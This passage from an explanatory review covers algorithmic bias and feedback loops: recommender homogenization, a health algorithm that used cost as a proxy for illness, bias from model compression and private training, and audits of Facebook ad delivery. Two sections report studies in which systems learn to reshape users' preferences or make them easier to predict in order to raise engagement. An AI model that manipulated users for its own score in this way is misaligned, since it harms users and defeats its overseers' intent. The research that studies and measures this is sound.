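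Retraining can converge to a bad model. Perdomo and colleagues show that stable and optimal models lie close together when ε is small compared with γ and the error formula meets an extra condition. However, *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs cases in which retraining converges to the model with the highest performative risk of all. In such a case, an engineer who saw the updates shrink would conclude that the system was working.

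### Recommenders that train on their own recommendations

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulates the feedback loop in a recommender system with 100 users whose tastes never change. At each step, ten new items appear and every user picks one, guided by a good but imperfect sense of what they will like and by the order in which the system lists the items. The paper compares four common kinds of recommender with one that ranks items at random and an ideal one that ranks them by how much each user would enjoy them.

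They measured how similar two users were by dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number at least one had chosen. Users with similar tastes should choose some of the same items, so they used the ideal recommender as the baseline. When the systems were trained only once, users became slightly too similar and then gradually returned to the ideal level. When the systems were retrained at every step, all four common recommenders made users more alike than their tastes justified, and the excess kept growing without making users any better off. The users who benefited least were generally those who had become most like their nearest neighbors.

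The systems that trained once first collected 50 rounds of choices made without a recommender, while the ones that retrained had only 10, so having less initial data may explain some of the difference between single and repeated training. The link between similarity and lost benefit is only a correlation, and people with unusual tastes might get poor recommendations for other reasons.

Chaney and colleagues identify another problem with testing recommenders on old logs. Researchers widely use data from MovieLens, a film recommendation site that chose which films to recommend by collaborative filtering. Other systems that use collaborative filtering will probably score well on this data, partly because it records what a similar system showed people. In a preliminary trial, reweighting the records to offset this influence made users less alike and better off.

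A user's tastes can also change. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) simulated one user and a system that shows five of 100 items at each of 5,000 steps. Each item has an interest score that determines how likely the user is to click on it. For about half the items, a click raises the score by a small fixed amount and ignoring the item lowers it by the same amount. For the rest, the effect is reversed.

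For an item of the first kind with a step of 0.01, a user with a score of 1 clicks 73% of the time, so the score rises by an average of 0.0046 per showing. At a score of 3, the user clicks 95% of the time and the average rise is 0.009. Interest therefore grows faster as it increases, and dislike does the same below zero. Jiang and colleagues call a loop *degenerate* when interest moves arbitrarily far from where it began.

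As they expected, accurate systems got there sooner. The fastest was a system that knew which items would reinforce interest most strongly, followed by one that always knew the user's current interests. Two systems that had to learn from clicks were slower, and random recommendations were slowest. Better data would therefore make this problem worse. Adding a little random error to the well-informed system also sped it up, because it led the system to more reinforcing items, while larger errors slowed it down. The best remedies were to keep trying items at random and to keep adding new ones, so that no item came up too often, but a steady supply of new items did not prevent the problem in the two best-informed systems.

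Random recommendations also changed the user's interests, though slowly, so the recommender was not the only cause. Jiang and colleagues modeled the user's interests as self-reinforcing, and the recommender controlled how fast they changed.

### Making users easier to predict

The recommenders described so far changed people as a side effect, but a system might also learn to change people because doing so improves its score. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, observe that a system scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve by making better predictions or by changing its audience so that people become easier to predict. They call the incentive to change the audience *hidden* if the system doesn't act on it, for instance because the training procedure never connects an action with its later effects.

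One of their tests is a version of the prisoner's dilemma that a program plays against its past self. Cooperating loses half a point now and gains a full point on the next step. The researchers set the program's objective to count only points from the current step, so it should never cooperate, and with ordinary training it almost never did.

They then added *population-based training*, which runs many copies of a program side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large populations often learned to cooperate, because a copy that cooperated on one step scored better on the next and so was more likely to survive. Q-learning, another standard method, led to persistent cooperation in three of five runs without a population. The reward stayed the same throughout, and only the procedure for finding a good program changed. This complicates dividing an objective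 into goal, target, loss and decision rule, since the behavior changed while all four stayed the same.

Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender. In the simulation, showing an article raises a reader's interest in its topic, and readers who dislike what they see use the service less. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests more and narrowed the audience faster. Among recommenders with more than 60% accuracy, those trained with this method had changed their readers more than equally accurate ones trained without it. The researchers tried moving each copy to a different simulated environment at every step, so that it couldn't benefit from changes it had caused. This worked well in the simple tests but not in the news recommender.

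In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose checking how a recommender would change users' preferences before anyone deploys it. They train a model on logs of what users saw and chose, and use it to predict how users' preferences would move under the new recommender. They then compare that movement with changes that seem safe. Their two rough standards are the preferences users started with and the "natural" ones they would develop if they saw random items. Finally, they add both standards to the recommender's objective, so that it also rewards items users would have valued under those preferences.

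They tested the idea on simulated users who gradually adopt whatever preferences are easiest to satisfy. Some preferences make a user's choices more predictable, which allows more engagement. In the table, the short-sighted recommender maximizes immediate engagement, and the long-term one uses reinforcement learning to maximize total engagement. These figures come from training directly on the simulated users.

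| Measure | Short-sighted | Long-term | Long-term, with the safe standards added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Value by initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Value by "natural" preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement by steering users toward one set of preferences. Judged by users' original preferences, or by those they would otherwise have developed, its recommendations had negative value. The short-term recommender pushed users the same way, but less strongly. Changing the objective fixed most of this problem but reduced engagement by about 30% relative to the long-term recommender. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight, but a company that depends on advertising would probably disagree.

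The last column's high scores are not surprising, since the researchers trained that recommender on the measures in the table. In a harder test, they used only logs to learn a model of users, and recommenders trained on that model did nearly as well as those trained on the users themselves. The learned model also ranked the systems correctly, but it overestimated the worst one's combined score, at 7.17 instead of the true 3.36. A company relying on such a model might notice that a recommender was manipulative but underestimate how manipulative it was.

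### Segregation without a ranking algorithm

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, challenge the importance that all these simulations give the recommender. They simulated a social network of 500 users, each played by the language model GPT-4o-mini with a personality based on a respondent to an American election survey. Over 10,000 steps, the users posted about news stories, reposted each other and chose whom to follow.

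The network split along party lines. Over five runs, an average of about 92% of the links were within a party, or −0.84 on a scale from −1 (everyone follows only their own side) to 1 (everyone follows only the other side). A tenth of the users had 75–80% of the followers. More partisan users were slightly more popular, with a correlation of 0.11. Larooij and Törnberg conclude that a feedback loop can produce such problems without recommendation algorithms. In this loop, people repost what provokes them, readers discover new accounts through reposts, and the accounts they follow determine what they see next.

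However, their basic network had a simple ranking algorithm. Half of each user's feed came from strangers, and posts with more reposts were more likely to appear in that half. A second version, which showed strangers' posts in order of time, is better evidence. The most popular user's followers fell from about 203 to 56, so ranking by reposts had caused much of the inequality in followers. But political segregation did not fall, and the link between partisanship and popularity grew stronger. Favoring posts that scored well for empathy and reasoning reduced segregation only from −0.84 to −0.74.

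Segregation in this network didn't require ranking by popularity. It is harder to say whether the loop was responsible. The language model chose whom to follow after reading short biographies, and it may have learned from its training text that Democrats follow Democrats. Hiding the biographies changed little, but partisanship could still show in the posts. Two other language models produced the same general pattern, but they may share its stereotypes. The simulation measured only who followed whom, so it doesn't show that anyone's opinions became more extreme.

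### How large the effects are in practice

A simulation can prove that a loop is possible and show which part drives it, because the researcher can change one part and run it again. It cannot show how large the effect is in the real world unless its numbers come from real-world data, and in most of this work they don't. Krueger and colleagues state that they designed their simulated news readers to change. Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which manipulation would be rewarded, and note that nobody had yet measured how much occurs in practice. Such choices can greatly affect the result. In the policing table, the same loop gives one neighborhood either 59% of the patrols or nearly all of them after ten years, depending on how long the department keeps its records.

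Language models make simulated users more lifelike, but not necessarily more accurate. In a separate review, *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), Larooij and Törnberg found that researchers rarely address validation adequately, and argued that language models may make it harder because the reasons for their behavior are hard to inspect. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) cites a review in which most of the studies that checked found less variety among simulated people than among real ones. It also warns that results can depend on the wording of the prompt and the model version.

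*Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (Li, Wertz and colleagues, 2026) compared a simulation with an experiment on people. The study gave 13,835 simulated users feeds of 40 real Twitter posts. Adding two news posts to each feed raised the share of users' likes, comments and other actions that went to news from 1.1% to 7.6%, and adding four raised it to 12%. The effect was in the same direction in the human experiment, and roughly the same size for each extra share of news in the feed. Placing the two added posts at or near the top raised the figure to 40.8%, but the comparison with people didn't cover that change. The comparison also didn't test a feedback loop, because the simulation drew a new random feed at each step, whatever the users had done before.

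Logs from real platforms have the opposite weakness. Jiang and colleagues cite an analysis of MovieLens which found that the films the site recommended and the films people watched both became less varied over time. A feedback loop would produce this pattern, but people might also have settled into their favorite genres without recommendations. The log contains no comparable group who used the site without recommendations, so separating the two explanations requires an experiment that gives real users different feeds.

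## Studies that keep the data and change the target or the training method

The clearest study that keeps the data fixed and changes the objective concerns a program for very sick patients in American hospitals.

### A health program that ranked patients by cost

"High-risk care management" programs give patients with complicated illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. This help is expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to find the patients who need it most. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people in the United States each year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used product at a large academic hospital, using its scores and the underlying records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically selected patients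 with scores in the top 3% for its program and asked doctors to consider enrolling anyone else above the 55th percentile.

At the cutoff for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes and anemia than white patients with the same scores. The software predicted how much each patient would cost in the coming year without using race, and its predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059.

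Cost is a poor proxy for illness. Caring for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than caring for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, probably because of barriers to care, lower trust in the health system and differences in how doctors treat them. Even software that predicted cost perfectly would therefore tend to rank a Black patient below an equally sick white one.

To test this explanation, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the same two thirds of the records. The models differed only in what they predicted. The table shows whom each model put in the top 3% when tested on the remaining third.

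| What the model predicts | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target nearly doubled the Black share, and the data can't explain the difference because it stayed the same.

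The paper's abstract gives a larger figure, a rise in the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5% if the bias were removed. That figure comes from a simulation, not from retraining. The researchers kept replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The swaps relied on how sick people actually turned out to be, which isn't available in advance, so the 26.7% is a better guide to what a new target could achieve.

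Doctors corrected very little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of enrolled patients, and would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores.

The software's manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost, with everything else unchanged. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

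The new target may have a milder form of the same fault. Counts of chronic conditions also come from medical records, and people who see doctors less often may have undiagnosed illnesses.

Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, reexamined the case using artificial patient records released by Obermeyer's team. They trained two models that differed only in their target and converted both models' outputs into predicted numbers of chronic conditions. The model trained on cost underestimated Black patients' conditions by about 0.60 more than white patients'. The gap was nearly four fifths smaller, at 0.13, for the model trained on health. The cost model also overestimated women's illness relative to men's by 0.73 conditions, a bias that the health model did not show.

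The commercial score had a similar racial gap, and Modenesi and colleagues found two reasons for it. The score underestimated illness for all patients with high blood pressure and many earlier conditions, and Black patients were more likely to be in that group (49%, compared with 33% of white patients). Within that group, it underestimated illness more for Black patients than for white patients. These figures describe the artificial records, which may differ from the real ones.

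### Is a bad target a data problem?

Obermeyer has described the cause of the bias both as the data and as the objective. The 2019 paper says fixing the bias doesn't require a new way of fitting the model, and that "we must change the data we feed the algorithm", meaning the labels. In the summary of the talk *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm that Guides Health Decisions for Millions*, Obermeyer traces the problem to the software's "objective function".

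Several medical papers classify the case as a data problem. *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* (2026) cites it as proof that training data can be a source of bias, and *High-reward, high-risk technologies?* (2025) discusses it under historical biases in the data. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* (2026) classifies poor proxies in general as "labeling bias", a kind of measurement error.

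This view is partly right, because the target is a column in the dataset, and that column reflects unequal access to care. If equally sick people had received equally costly care, predicting cost would have done little harm.

But more records of Black patients' costs would not have helped, just as adding more women did not help the model that rated job applicants. The hospital already had the records of illness, so nobody had to collect or correct any data to get the results in the table. Only the objective changed, because the model was trained to predict a different column.

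The objection is stronger when nobody has recorded the outcome that matters. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, gives the example of the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, which wanted to detect welfare fraud. Fraud depends on intent, which is hard to establish, so the department used inaccurate claims as the target instead, and these include honest mistakes. A better target would require new records, so in this case a bad objective and inadequate data are the same problem.

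Coston proposes a test for such cases. Suppose a college wants a model to predict which applicants will thrive. The college can't observe that directly, but it can check how well the model predicts several reasonable proxies, such as grades and later employment, and how well it predicts something it shouldn't, such as race. The model passes only if it predicts every reasonable proxy better than it predicts race, after an adjustment that makes the comparisons fair. In Coston's admissions example, a model passed the test for gender but not for race. Coston argues that a failure should make developers reconsider what they are trying to predict, although it doesn't prove that the model is really predicting race.

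When the records do contain several possible targets, a small sample may be enough to choose between them. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) compares the same three health targets using 1,024 patient records, about 3% of those available, and reports that this sample was enough to identify the least biased one.

### Making models smaller

Developers often compress a model so that it runs faster or fits on a phone. They can delete some of its connections (*pruning*) or store its numbers less precisely (*quantization*). The training data and the target stay the same.

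In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (2020), Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues trained networks to recognize blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Removing 95% of the connections reduced accuracy only from 94.7% to 93.4%, but the rate at which the network mistook other hair for blond rose by 50% for men and 6% for women. Blond men made up less than 1% of the training photographs and blond women 14%. They conclude that compression preserves overall accuracy while making networks less accurate on rare groups.

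Their results for men and women are less clear than this suggests. The percentages are increases relative to small starting rates, and the men's rate rose only from 0.9% to about 1.4%. The total error rate rose by about 25% for both sexes, and the share of blond people the network missed rose more for women. The difference by age is clearer, since the total error rate rose by 36% for older people and 21% for younger ones.

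In a more recent study of speech recognition, *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*, Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar (2026) removed layers from the part of a system that processes sound, then retrained the part that connects it to a language model. With two of the 32 layers removed, the overall word error rate fell slightly, from 21.6% to 21.1%, but the rate for Black speakers rose from 27.2% to 28.1%. A developer who checked only the overall rate would have thought the smaller model was better.

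With eight layers removed, the error rate was 51.0% for Black speakers and 26.5% for Asian speakers. The gap grew from 13.5 to 24.5 percentage points, but the error rate for Black speakers was about twice that for Asian speakers both before and after the removal. In another set of English, Danish and Dutch recordings, gaps between accents did not clearly widen.

Compression doesn't always hurt the same groups. In *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) tested 50 quantized models. Up to 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased even when the average bias score did not change. Bias worsened by as much as 18.6% for some groups and improved by as much as 14.1% for others.

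Like Dooley and colleagues' comparison of network designs, these studies are evidence against the data being the only cause. They don't show that the objective is a cause, because compression doesn't change what a model is supposed to predict.

### Protecting privacy

A trained model can reveal information about the people in its training data. *Differential privacy* is a mathematical limit on how much the model can reveal about any one of them. Developers usually achieve it by capping how far each example can change the model during training, which is called *clipping*, and adding random noise.

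Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, show that differentially private training reduces accuracy more for some groups than for others. In one experiment, they trained a network on handwritten digits after cutting the number of 8s from 5,851 to 500. With ordinary training, it recognized 97% of 8s and 99% of 2s. With private training, it recognized 77% of 8s and 98% of 2s.

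Clipping alone and noise alone each reduced accuracy on 8s to 93%, so most of the damage came from combining them. A typical training batch of 256 images contains only two or three 8s. The network recognizes them poorly, so each one would normally change it a lot. Clipping prevents these large changes, and the noise then obscures much of what remains. The method doesn't refer to particular digits or groups of people, but in another experiment a private model for classifying gender lost more accuracy on darker-skinned faces, which made up 500 of its 30,000 photographs.

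The researchers had made the data lopsided, and this contributed to the harm. In *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025) tested private training on six datasets and found that it widened the gap in accuracy between groups on four of them. Choosing the training settings for private training narrowed the gap on two of those four, and removed the extra gap on only one. The result also depended on the measure. On an income dataset, private training widened the gap between men and women in accuracy but not in another common measure of performance.

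Demelius and colleagues conclude that the effects of the data and the algorithm are intertwined even when researchers compare models trained on the same data. They also cite work showing that private training can reduce accuracy more for an over-represented group than for others if that group's examples are more complex. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026), a theoretical paper, traces the unequal loss of accuracy to clipping, imbalance in the data and differences between the groups' features.

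### Outputs more lopsided than the data

*Men Also Like Shopping* (2017) reports that models that predict several connected labels at once can amplify the gender bias in their training data.

This can happen in the same way as with the blurry cats and dogs. Suppose that 70 of 100 photographs of people cooking show women and 30 show men, and that half of each group are too unclear to tell which. A model that always gives the likelier answer will label all 50 unclear photographs as women. With the 35 clear photographs of women, that makes 85 labeled as women. The data accounts for 70 of these, and the extra 15 come from the rule for choosing an answer, although the rule would have had no majority to exaggerate if the data had been evenly split.

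The paper's remedy is to constrain the model's answers across the whole collection. In the invented example, this could mean requiring that about 70% of the people the model labels as cooking are women.

### When better data helps

*Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, is the best-known evidence for blaming the data. It showed that commercial face analysis systems were less accurate for some groups than for others. Hooker and colleagues cite it as an example of harm from datasets that include too few people with darker skin. Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus similarly say in a 2020 *Nature* article (reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*) that software which struggles to detect Black faces probably learned mostly from white ones. This explanation is plausible, but testing finished products can't confirm it because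 they differ in more than their data.

Experiments that change the data give more direct support. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov varied the number of 8s in the training data and found that the network's accuracy on 8s depended on that number, even with ordinary training. Kolluri and colleagues cite a study in which extra training aimed at under-represented speakers reduced errors on those speakers' speech.

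General training may not help everyone equally. Kolluri and colleagues also adjusted their system's language model, using the same general collection of recordings. Error rates fell for every group, but by a smaller proportion for Black speakers than for Asian speakers.

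## Ad experiments that separate the platform's choices from the advertiser's

Obermeyer's team could train new models on the hospital's records and see what changed. Outside researchers who study advertising platforms don't have the platforms' records or models, but they can buy ads, and platforms give advertisers a rough breakdown of who saw them.

In *targeting*, the advertiser picks an audience for an ad, such as all adults in the United States. In *ad delivery*, the platform picks which members of that audience get the ad. Ali and colleagues point out that public debate about discriminatory ads, like the platforms' own comments, had mostly concerned targeting. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021) adds the advertiser's goal as a third possible source of skew. The advertiser selects this goal from the platform's menu, which includes options such as reaching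 many people or getting clicks. An experiment has to hold the targeting and the goal fixed to isolate the effect of delivery.

### How an ad wins an auction

When someone on Facebook scrolls to a space for an ad, the system holds an auction among the ads whose target audience includes that person. The ad with the highest total value (bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score) wins.

Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023) explains where these numbers come from. A machine learning model predicts the action rate from behavior such as clicking on ads, engaging with Facebook pages and installing apps. The quality score reflects how often people hide the ad and whether it has signs of low quality, such as sensational language. Advertisers often just set a budget and let Facebook bid for them. According to Imana and colleagues, Meta's machine learning controls all three numbers,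 and advertisers can't see any of them.

Suppose a gym bids $1.00 per click and a furniture shop bids $0.60, and each ad has a quality score worth 0.3 cents. If a person has a 2% chance of clicking on the gym's ad and a 4% chance of clicking on the shop's, the gym's total value is 2.3 cents and the shop's is 2.7 cents, so the shop wins despite its lower bid. If the next person has a 3% chance of clicking on the gym's ad and a 2% chance of clicking on the shop's, the gym wins with 3.3 cents to the shop's 1.5.

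A group can miss out on an ad because rival advertisers bid more to reach it or because its estimated action rate is lower, as in the invented examples about prices and age. An outsider can test the first possibility by changing an ad's budget and the second by changing its content.

### A science careers ad that reached more men

For *Algorithmic Bias?* (2019), Lambrecht and Tucker advertised a small careers website on Facebook in 191 countries. The ad gave information about careers in science, technology, engineering and math, and targeted everyone aged 18 or over. They offered up to 20 cents per click, and later raised this to as much as 60 cents in 29 countries, mostly wealthy ones, where the ad had reached too few people.

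| Age | Views by men | Views by women | Clicks per 1,000 views, men | Clicks per 1,000 views, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 746,719 | 649,590 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 25–34 | 662,996 | 495,996 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 35–44 | 412,457 | 283,596 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 45–54 | 307,701 | 224,809 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 55–64 | 209,608 | 176,454 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 65 and over | 192,317 | 153,470 | 1.6 | 2.1 |

Men got about 28% more views than women overall, and 45% more among people aged 35 to 44. The gap in the number of people reached was larger, because women who saw the ad tended to see it more often than men did. Yet women of every age clicked at a higher rate than men.

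Lambrecht and Tucker considered several explanations. Women might spend less time on Facebook, but the company's figures showed that they were more active than men. The system might have learned from inequality in each country. However, the gap in people reached was not significantly related to women's employment, girls' schooling, a World Bank index of gender equality or national income. (When they repeated this analysis with views instead of people, two relationships were significant, but they pointed in opposite directions. The gap was wider in countries where more women worked and narrower in countries where girls got more secondary education.)

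The remaining possible explanation was price. The website had offered the same maximum for men's and women's clicks, so if women cost more, its ad would lose more auctions for them. An advertiser doesn't pay for auctions it loses, so women could have cost more even though the website paid almost exactly the same for each group's clicks, about 12 cents each. Lambrecht and Tucker therefore collected the bids that Facebook recommended for reaching each group. These averaged 45 cents and were about 5 cents higher for women. They estimated that the difference was about 12 cents at ages 25 to 34 and 10 cents at ages 35 to 44, where the gap in views was also wide. The match is imperfect, since the difference was only about 3 cents at ages 45 to 54, and men of that age still got 37% more views.

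In Scientific American's *Science Career Ads Are Disproportionately Seen by Men*, Tucker said that "female eyeballs are more expensive". Showing ads to women may cost more because women buy more. At an online retailer of household goods, women who clicked on an ad were more likely than men to put something in their shopping cart.

Women's higher click rate covers only the women who were shown the ad, so it doesn't establish that women in general were more interested. Suppose men and women are equally interested, but other advertisers bid more for women. The careers ad will then win the auction to reach a woman only if her estimated action rate is unusually high, so the women who see it will click more often than the men who see it. The click rates therefore fit the price explanation. They would also fit a system that underestimated women's interest, since only the most interested women would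 then get the ad. But they count against the simplest explanation based on click data, that women seldom click on such ads and the system has accurately learned this.

Smaller tests in the United States gave mixed support for the price explanation. On Google's ad network, the ad got 38,000 views from men and 26,817 from women, and women again clicked more often. On Instagram, men got 86% of the views, but they also clicked about twice as often, so click data could explain that result. On Twitter, men got 56% of the views, yet the campaign spent about 71 cents per 1,000 views by men and 59 cents per 1,000 views by women. These costs give no sign that women were more expensive to reach there, although Twitter charged for clicks and other responses rather than for views.

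In *STEM and teens*, Cecere, Jean and colleagues (2019) found that girls in a French field experiment got an average of 24 fewer ad views than boys. They rule out cost because views were equally expensive for both. But equal prices for the views an ad wins don't rule out cost, as the 12-cent clicks on Facebook show.

Corpus and Koenecke worked with a state agency that used Google Search ads in 2024 to tell people about help for small businesses. The agency wanted to reach men and women equally, but the ads consistently favored users whom Google had labeled as male.

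Lambrecht and Tucker call their evidence for the price explanation "suggestive rather than conclusive" because they could not observe the auctions. They add that publishing the platform's code would not have revealed the imbalance. Readers would have seen a system that tried to keep advertisers' costs down, and could not have predicted the result without knowing the prices of different audiences. Lambrecht and Tucker also tried to fix the imbalance by running separate campaigns for men and women, but Facebook rejected these ads because its rules against employment discrimination didn't allow an advertiser to exclude either gender.

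### The same ad on different budgets

Ali and colleagues tested the price explanation more directly. They ran the same ad with the same audience on Facebook at daily budgets of $1, $2, $5, $10, $20 and $50, and repeated each several times.

The ads with very low budgets reached an audience that was over 55% men, and those with high budgets reached one that was under 45% men. The correlation between budget and the share of men was −0.88 when the ads targeted all adult Facebook users in the United States, and −0.73 when they targeted people matched to randomly generated phone numbers.

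This is much stronger evidence than recommended bids. The copies of the ad were identical except for their budgets, so the system should have predicted that a given person was equally likely to click on any of them. A small budget buys the cheapest views, as in the invented price example, and in this test those views more often came from men.

### Changing the ad and keeping everything else the same

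To study the other half of the formula, Ali and colleagues used what researchers now call a *paired-ad audit*. They ran an ad for bodybuilding and an ad for cosmetics at the same time, with the same budget and target audience, and compared who saw them. On average, over 75% of the people who saw the bodybuilding ad were men, and over 90% of those who saw the cosmetics ad were women.

Running the ads at the same time matters because prices change during the day, and men and women may use Facebook at different hours. Ads that run at the same time have the same potential audience and the same rival advertisers, so they should reach similar mixes of people if content plays no part in delivery. That mix might not be half men and half women, because women could cost more to reach, but that would affect both ads.

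Under the auction formula, two ads could reach different shares of men and women even if neither appeals more to one gender. If both men and women are twice as likely to click on one ad as on the other, that ad has a higher total value in every auction, much as if its advertiser had bid more, so it will win more of the expensive auctions for women. This effect is probably too small to explain the results for the bodybuilding and cosmetics ads. In the budget test, multiplying the budget by 50 changed the share of men by a little over ten percentage points, while those two ads differed by more than 65.

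Ali and colleagues then removed parts of the ads to find out which parts affected the audience's gender mix. With only a link and a blank picture, the bodybuilding ad's audience was 48% men and the cosmetics ad's was 40%. Adding the headline and text changed little. Adding the picture restored nearly all of the original difference.

When each ad ran with the other's picture from the start, the skew was weaker than when the picture and text matched. The ad with a bodybuilding picture and cosmetics text came closest to an even split.

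In another test, Ali and colleagues let the original ads run for six and a half hours and then swapped the pictures. Within an hour, the shares of men and women had reversed. Men's and women's click rates didn't change significantly, so they concluded that people's responses to the new pictures were unlikely to have caused the reversal. The skew had also been present from the start of the campaign, before the system could have learned much from the ads' own results.

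### Pictures that nobody could see

These results suggested that Facebook's software was analyzing the pictures and predicting who would like them. But viewers could see the pictures too, so their reactions might still have affected the results. Ali and colleagues found a way to rule this out.

Image files can store a transparency value for each pixel. The researchers took five pictures stereotypically of interest to men and five stereotypically of interest to women, and made copies that were 98% transparent. On a white background, these copies looked blank to people, but the files still held the picture data. Fully transparent copies would not have worked, because Facebook recognized them as identical and would not accept them again. The researchers aimed some of the ads at themselves to check that the images appeared blank.

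The experiment used the ten ordinary pictures, ten nearly transparent copies of them and five truly blank images, all with the same text, link and budget. When the target audience came from random phone numbers, men made up about 43% of the people reached by ads with "male" pictures and 39% of those reached by ads with "female" pictures. When the target audience was all adult users in the United States, the figures were about 60% and 45%. In both tests, the invisible copies produced almost the same split as the visible pictures.

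Viewers could not have reacted differently to pictures they couldn't see, so the difference must have come from software that read the files. Ali and colleagues don't know how the software classified the pictures or what it had learned from.

The difference was greater in the larger audience. With more people to choose from, the system can find more of those it expects to click. Limits on targeting push advertisers toward broad audiences, which may give the platform more influence over who sees an ad.

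### Job ads, housing ads and race

Most of these test ads were harmless, and Ali and colleagues don't argue that every skew is wrong. Few people would object if cosmetics ads mostly reached women, but US law restricts discrimination in ads for jobs and housing.

The researchers advertised 11 kinds of job, with links to real job listings. Each job had five ads, showing a white man, a white woman, a Black man, a Black woman or no person. All 55 ads ran at the same time for 24 hours, with the same target audience, the same budget and the same goal of getting clicks.

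In the most extreme cases, ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, and ads for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85% female. Ads for taxi jobs reached an audience that was 75% Black. Ads for janitors reached an audience that was over 65% female and over 75% Black, averaged over the five pictures.

Facebook reports the gender of an ad's viewers but not their race, so the researchers had to infer race from viewers' locations. North Carolina publishes voter records that include each person's race and address, and often a phone number. Facebook lets advertisers upload lists of people they want to reach, and it reports how many views came from each region. For one audience, the researchers chose 400,000 white voters from the Wilmington and Raleigh–Durham regions and 400,000 Black voters from other parts of the state, including Charlotte and Greensboro.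 They could then infer that viewers in Raleigh–Durham were white and viewers in Charlotte were Black. About a tenth of views came from outside the chosen regions, so the researchers couldn't assign a race to those viewers.

As a check, they advertised lists of the year's best albums. The ads for a general list reached an audience that was 45% white, compared with 80% for a country music list and 13% for a hip-hop list.

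With this method, a difference between regions can look like a difference between races. People in Charlotte might be more interested in a certain kind of home than people in Raleigh, whatever their race. To control for this, the researchers ran each housing ad again with the regions reversed, targeting Black voters from Wilmington and Raleigh–Durham and white voters from the other regions. Ads for luxury rentals still reached an audience that was about 73% Black, compared with 51% for ads for cheap houses to buy. The evidence of skew is this difference between ads with the same target audience. The 73% alone doesn't show that delivery favored Black users, because a generic ad that linked to Google's home page also reached an audience that was over 70% Black.

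The job ads lacked this protection because they ran on a single larger audience in which all the white voters came from one set of regions and all the Black voters from another. Some of the racial difference could therefore reflect local demand for lumber workers or taxi drivers. The gender results don't have this problem because Facebook reports gender directly.

Ali and colleagues caution that their ads may not represent all ads for the same jobs. *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence on a much larger scale. Four of the five researchers work for Meta, one of them part-time, and they had access to 181,890 tests in which advertisers compared versions of a campaign. They checked whether the people who saw each version differed in age, gender and other characteristics, including 72 numbers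 that Meta uses to summarize a user's behavior. In 22% of these comparisons, the averages differed by more than a fifth of a standard deviation, a common threshold for a meaningful difference.

Many of those advertisers had deliberately given the versions different audiences or budgets. But differences remained in the 46,912 tests where the versions had the same audience, budget, bidding settings and goal. Burtch and colleagues describe this as intentional, since advertisers want to know how an ad will perform with the people the system chooses for it. They also compared people who were eligible to see a campaign with a random group from whom Meta withheld it. Only 0.16% of those comparisons passed the same threshold, so faulty randomization probably doesn't explain the differences between versions.

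### What the delivery system may have learned from past clicks

The advertiser's targeting cannot explain the skew in Ali and colleagues' paired tests, because every ad had the same targeting. The advertiser chose the words and pictures, but the platform decided how they affected who saw the ad.

Dividing the platform's share between data and objective is much harder. Software that sends bodybuilding pictures to men most likely learned the association from past clicks, given Meta's description of its predictions. Viewers couldn't see the pictures in the invisible-picture test, so their reactions to those pictures can't explain who was shown the ads, but the reactions of millions of people to earlier ads still could.

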